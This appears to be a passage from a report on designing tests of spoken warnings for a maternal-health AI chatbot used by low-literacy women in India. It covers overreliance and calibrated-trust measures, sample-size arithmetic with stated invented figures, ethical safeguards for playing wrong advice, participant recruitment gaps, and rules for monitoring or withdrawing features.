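The test needs to give a woman using the chatbot three choices: follow the advice, ask someone first, or ignore it. If she could only answer yes or no, a woman who wanted to check with an ASHA (a community health worker) would have to say no, and the company would record a rejection even though the disclosure had worked as intended. Advice to go to hospital for bleeding is the exception, because stopping to ask could delay her by hours.

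In the persona experiment, half of the answers were wrong. That gives plenty of data on mistakes, but a real chatbot is wrong much less often, and women who notice several errors in a row may become unusually wary. Including more right answers makes the test more realistic but longer. Some wrong answers should concern subjects that the message doesn't mention, such as food, in case the warning has made women trust what the chatbot says about them.

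A woman may also reject a wrong vaccine date because she already knows the right one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* handled this by asking people for their own answer first and counting only the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs. But answering first may make people think harder, and a woman using the chatbot at home won't answer first. If the company assigns women to groups at random, prior knowledge should be about equal in each group, so the company can skip this step.

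### Comparing two notices

Suppose the company tests two warnings with 300 women, 100 in each of three groups. One group hears a general warning, "This service makes mistakes. Be careful." Another hears the medicine line, "Ask an ASHA before you start or stop a medicine." The third hears no warning. Each woman then judges one right and one wrong answer about medicines. If she wants to ask an ASHA, a nurse plays the ASHA and gives correct advice. The company records each woman's final decision. All the figures are invented.

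| | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed (overreliance) | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
| General warning | 54 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 54 − 30 = 24 points |
| Medicine line | 86 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 86 − 30 = 56 points |

Both warnings cut overreliance from 50% to 30%, so a company that measured only overreliance would call them equally good. But the general warning made 40 of the 100 women reject whatever they heard. The other 60 behaved as if there had been no warning, following 90% of the right answers (54) and 50% of the wrong ones (30). A warning that frightened everyone into rejecting every answer would reduce overreliance to zero, but it would also eliminate calibrated trust.

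If the real chatbot gets 95 of 100 medicine answers right, either warning would stop a woman from following one wrong answer in every 100 she hears. The general warning would also stop her from following about 34 right answers, and the medicine line about four. The medicine line would probably work less well in practice, since a real ASHA may be away or mistaken.

The highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* produced a milder version of this pattern. On logic questions, people who saw it followed 38% of the wrong advice instead of 56%, but also 52% of the right advice instead of 66%. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they followed therefore grew only from 10 points to 14, compared with 27 points for the fixed reminder.

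### How many people to test

Suppose each woman judges one wrong answer and the company expects its notice to cut overreliance from 50% to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none (the 5% level). The usual formula multiplies the spread of the answers by 7.85, a number set by those two choices, and divides by the square of the expected difference:

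7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² = 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90 people per group

Slightly different formulas give 91 to 93, and the company should recruit a few more in case some women leave early. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more people, about 385 per group for a fall from 50% to 40%. A higher chance of detecting a difference also requires more people. Afolabi and colleagues calculated that they needed 137 people per group for 90% power to detect a 20-point difference in understanding.

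The company could recruit fewer women and play each of them more wrong answers, but a second response from the same woman adds less information than a first response from another, because a trusting woman tends to follow every wrong answer she hears. To estimate how many independent responses the data are worth, statisticians divide the total number of responses by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of responses per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four responses each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1.6, so each woman's four responses count as 2.5, and about 37 women per group would be enough. If ρ were 1, her four responses would count as one, and the company would still need 90 women per group. Wadhwa and colleagues collected 244 decisions from 61 ASHAs and estimated that these were worth 140 to 190 independent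 ones.

Women from the same village may also resemble each other or discuss the test, which reduces the information in the same way. A test with 100 women per group is still too small to show that a notice does no harm. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of correct answers that women follow would take about 200 women per group, so the smaller test could easily miss a fall of that size.

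### Testing again weeks later

The company should invite the women back after about six weeks and play them new answers on the same subjects. In the Gambian trial, understanding had probably halved within ten weeks, even with the better explanation. Taking the first test also teaches people, so some women should hear the message at the start but not be tested until the later visit. Their results will be closer to those of ordinary users.

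The follow-up test also needs to include women who have stopped using the chatbot. If the company tests only those who still use it, a warning that drove away half its listeners could look like a success.

Some forgetting is harmless. A woman may forget the opening message but still ask an ASHA (community health worker) about her tablets, because the chatbot repeats that advice with every answer about medicine. But if she forgets that she should go straight to hospital when she bleeds, the company has to find another way to remind her, because nothing else will prompt her before she asks the chatbot.

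### The ethics of playing wrong advice

This kind of test deliberately exposes pregnant women to false medical advice. Some will believe it, as even trained ASHAs did in the persona experiment, and they may repeat it to a sister before anyone corrects it.

If the company launches the chatbot without this test, women will hear its real mistakes and nobody will correct them. That justifies a careful test, but it doesn't justify playing every kind of wrong answer. The company shouldn't play one that could kill someone who remembered it, such as a claim that bleeding is normal. It can test that subject with the question about the neighbour instead. The other wrong answers should be about an invented woman, never the listener's own medicines. An outside ethics committee should approve all the wrong answers.

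Telling women beforehand which answers are false would ruin the test, but the interviewer can tell them that some answers are false and ask them not to act on any until the end of the session. This warning lets women know what they are agreeing to. It may make them warier than usual, but it should affect every group about equally. If a woman mentions a real symptom, the interviewer stops the test and helps her get care.

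Researchers normally debrief participants afterwards by explaining what was false and why. Wadhwa and colleagues did this at the end of each session. Zhou and colleagues gave people the full list of risks, warned them that no professional had checked the sample conversations and directed them to reliable help. Neither paper reports testing whether people left with the right information. For women who read little, the debriefing should be spoken and include teach-back, in which the interviewer returns to the subject of each wrong answer, gives the correct advice and asks the woman to repeat it. The interviewer should do this even if the woman has to leave early, and should phone or visit a few days later to check. The recordings should stay on the interviewer's phone so that nobody can forward them.

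### Who has taken part so far

Most experiments on AI warnings and trust have recruited people through online panels, whose members complete surveys for money. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) had 4,927 participants from Prolific, one such panel, who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Matching on those traits doesn't bring in people who can't read a survey. Zhou and colleagues also used Prolific, and recruited only English readers who had completed at least 99% of their earlier tasks. They acknowledge that the people left out may be most at risk of relying on AI too much.

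Raees and Papangelis classed the participants in 20 of their 22 experiments as novices. In this research, a novice is someone without expertise in the subject or in AI, who may have used computers for decades, so the label doesn't imply little digital literacy.

Studies in several countries often have the same gap. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) covered seven countries, all rich and Western, and notes that such research leaves out South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) had a broader sample of 1,100 people in ten countries, including 100 each in India, Nigeria and Brazil, and the Indian survey was in Hindi. But these people also came from a panel, and the researchers excluded anyone whose written answers were incoherent, which ruled out people who can't write.

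Researchers who do reach women with little schooling sometimes avoid disclosure. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a survey in which an AI interviewed such women. The researchers didn't tell them it was an AI because they feared that explaining this properly would take extra training. They left testing disclosure to future work.

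In the most relevant experiments on chatbot advice, ASHAs, who are trained health workers, judged mock-ups. The existing evidence therefore doesn't establish whether a particular warning works for women like the wife. A warning might even increase trust, since a word like "machine" can reassure a newcomer. Adding 5,000 readers to a panel wouldn't show how people who can't read would respond.

### Monitoring the chatbot and withdrawing features

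A successful test applies only to the chatbot and users the company tested. A new language model can make different mistakes, and later users may know less about phones than the first ones. The company should repeat the comprehension and behaviour tests with new users every few months and before any major change to the software.

Since the company keeps no conversations, staff can send the chatbot their own spoken questions each week and have doctors review the replies. The company can also count how many people stop after the opening message, which doesn't require keeping what anyone said. It can pay ASHAs to report harm and give families a phone number that a person answers.

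If staff ask 100 questions about medicines and find no dangerous answers, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as 3%. If women ask the chatbot 1,000 such questions a month, it could give them up to 30 dangerous answers. If they follow 30% of those (the overreliance rate), they would act on up to nine. With a better notice that cut overreliance to 20%, they would still act on up to six.

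At some point, the company has to stop rewriting the warning and change the service. There are no established thresholds for this, so the following rules are a judgement:

| What the company finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Women don't know a word in the message | Reword it |
| Women understand the message but forget it | Repeat it when it is relevant |
| Women can explain the medicine line but still follow dangerous advice | Stop answering those medicine questions |
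| Every version of the warning makes women reject right advice as often as wrong | Drop the warning and fix or remove the feature |
| Relatives act on forwarded medicine advice despite the label on the recording | Stop giving that advice in recordings |
| The saved due month exposes a woman to harm at home | Turn off saving for everyone |

The company should set these rules before launch, when it has no users or income to lose. One serious injury may be enough to suspend a feature while doctors investigate, even if the average results look good. But withdrawing a feature takes away the right answers along with the wrong ones, and some women have nobody else to ask. It is often better to remove only the risky part. For example, the chatbot could stop discussing doses but still explain how to take iron tablets, using a text that doctors have approved.

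The company must also reach women who have already heard the bad advice. It has deleted their questions and can't tell who they are, so it should send the same spoken correction to everyone who has used the service. Sending everyone the same message also keeps each woman's questions private on a shared phone.
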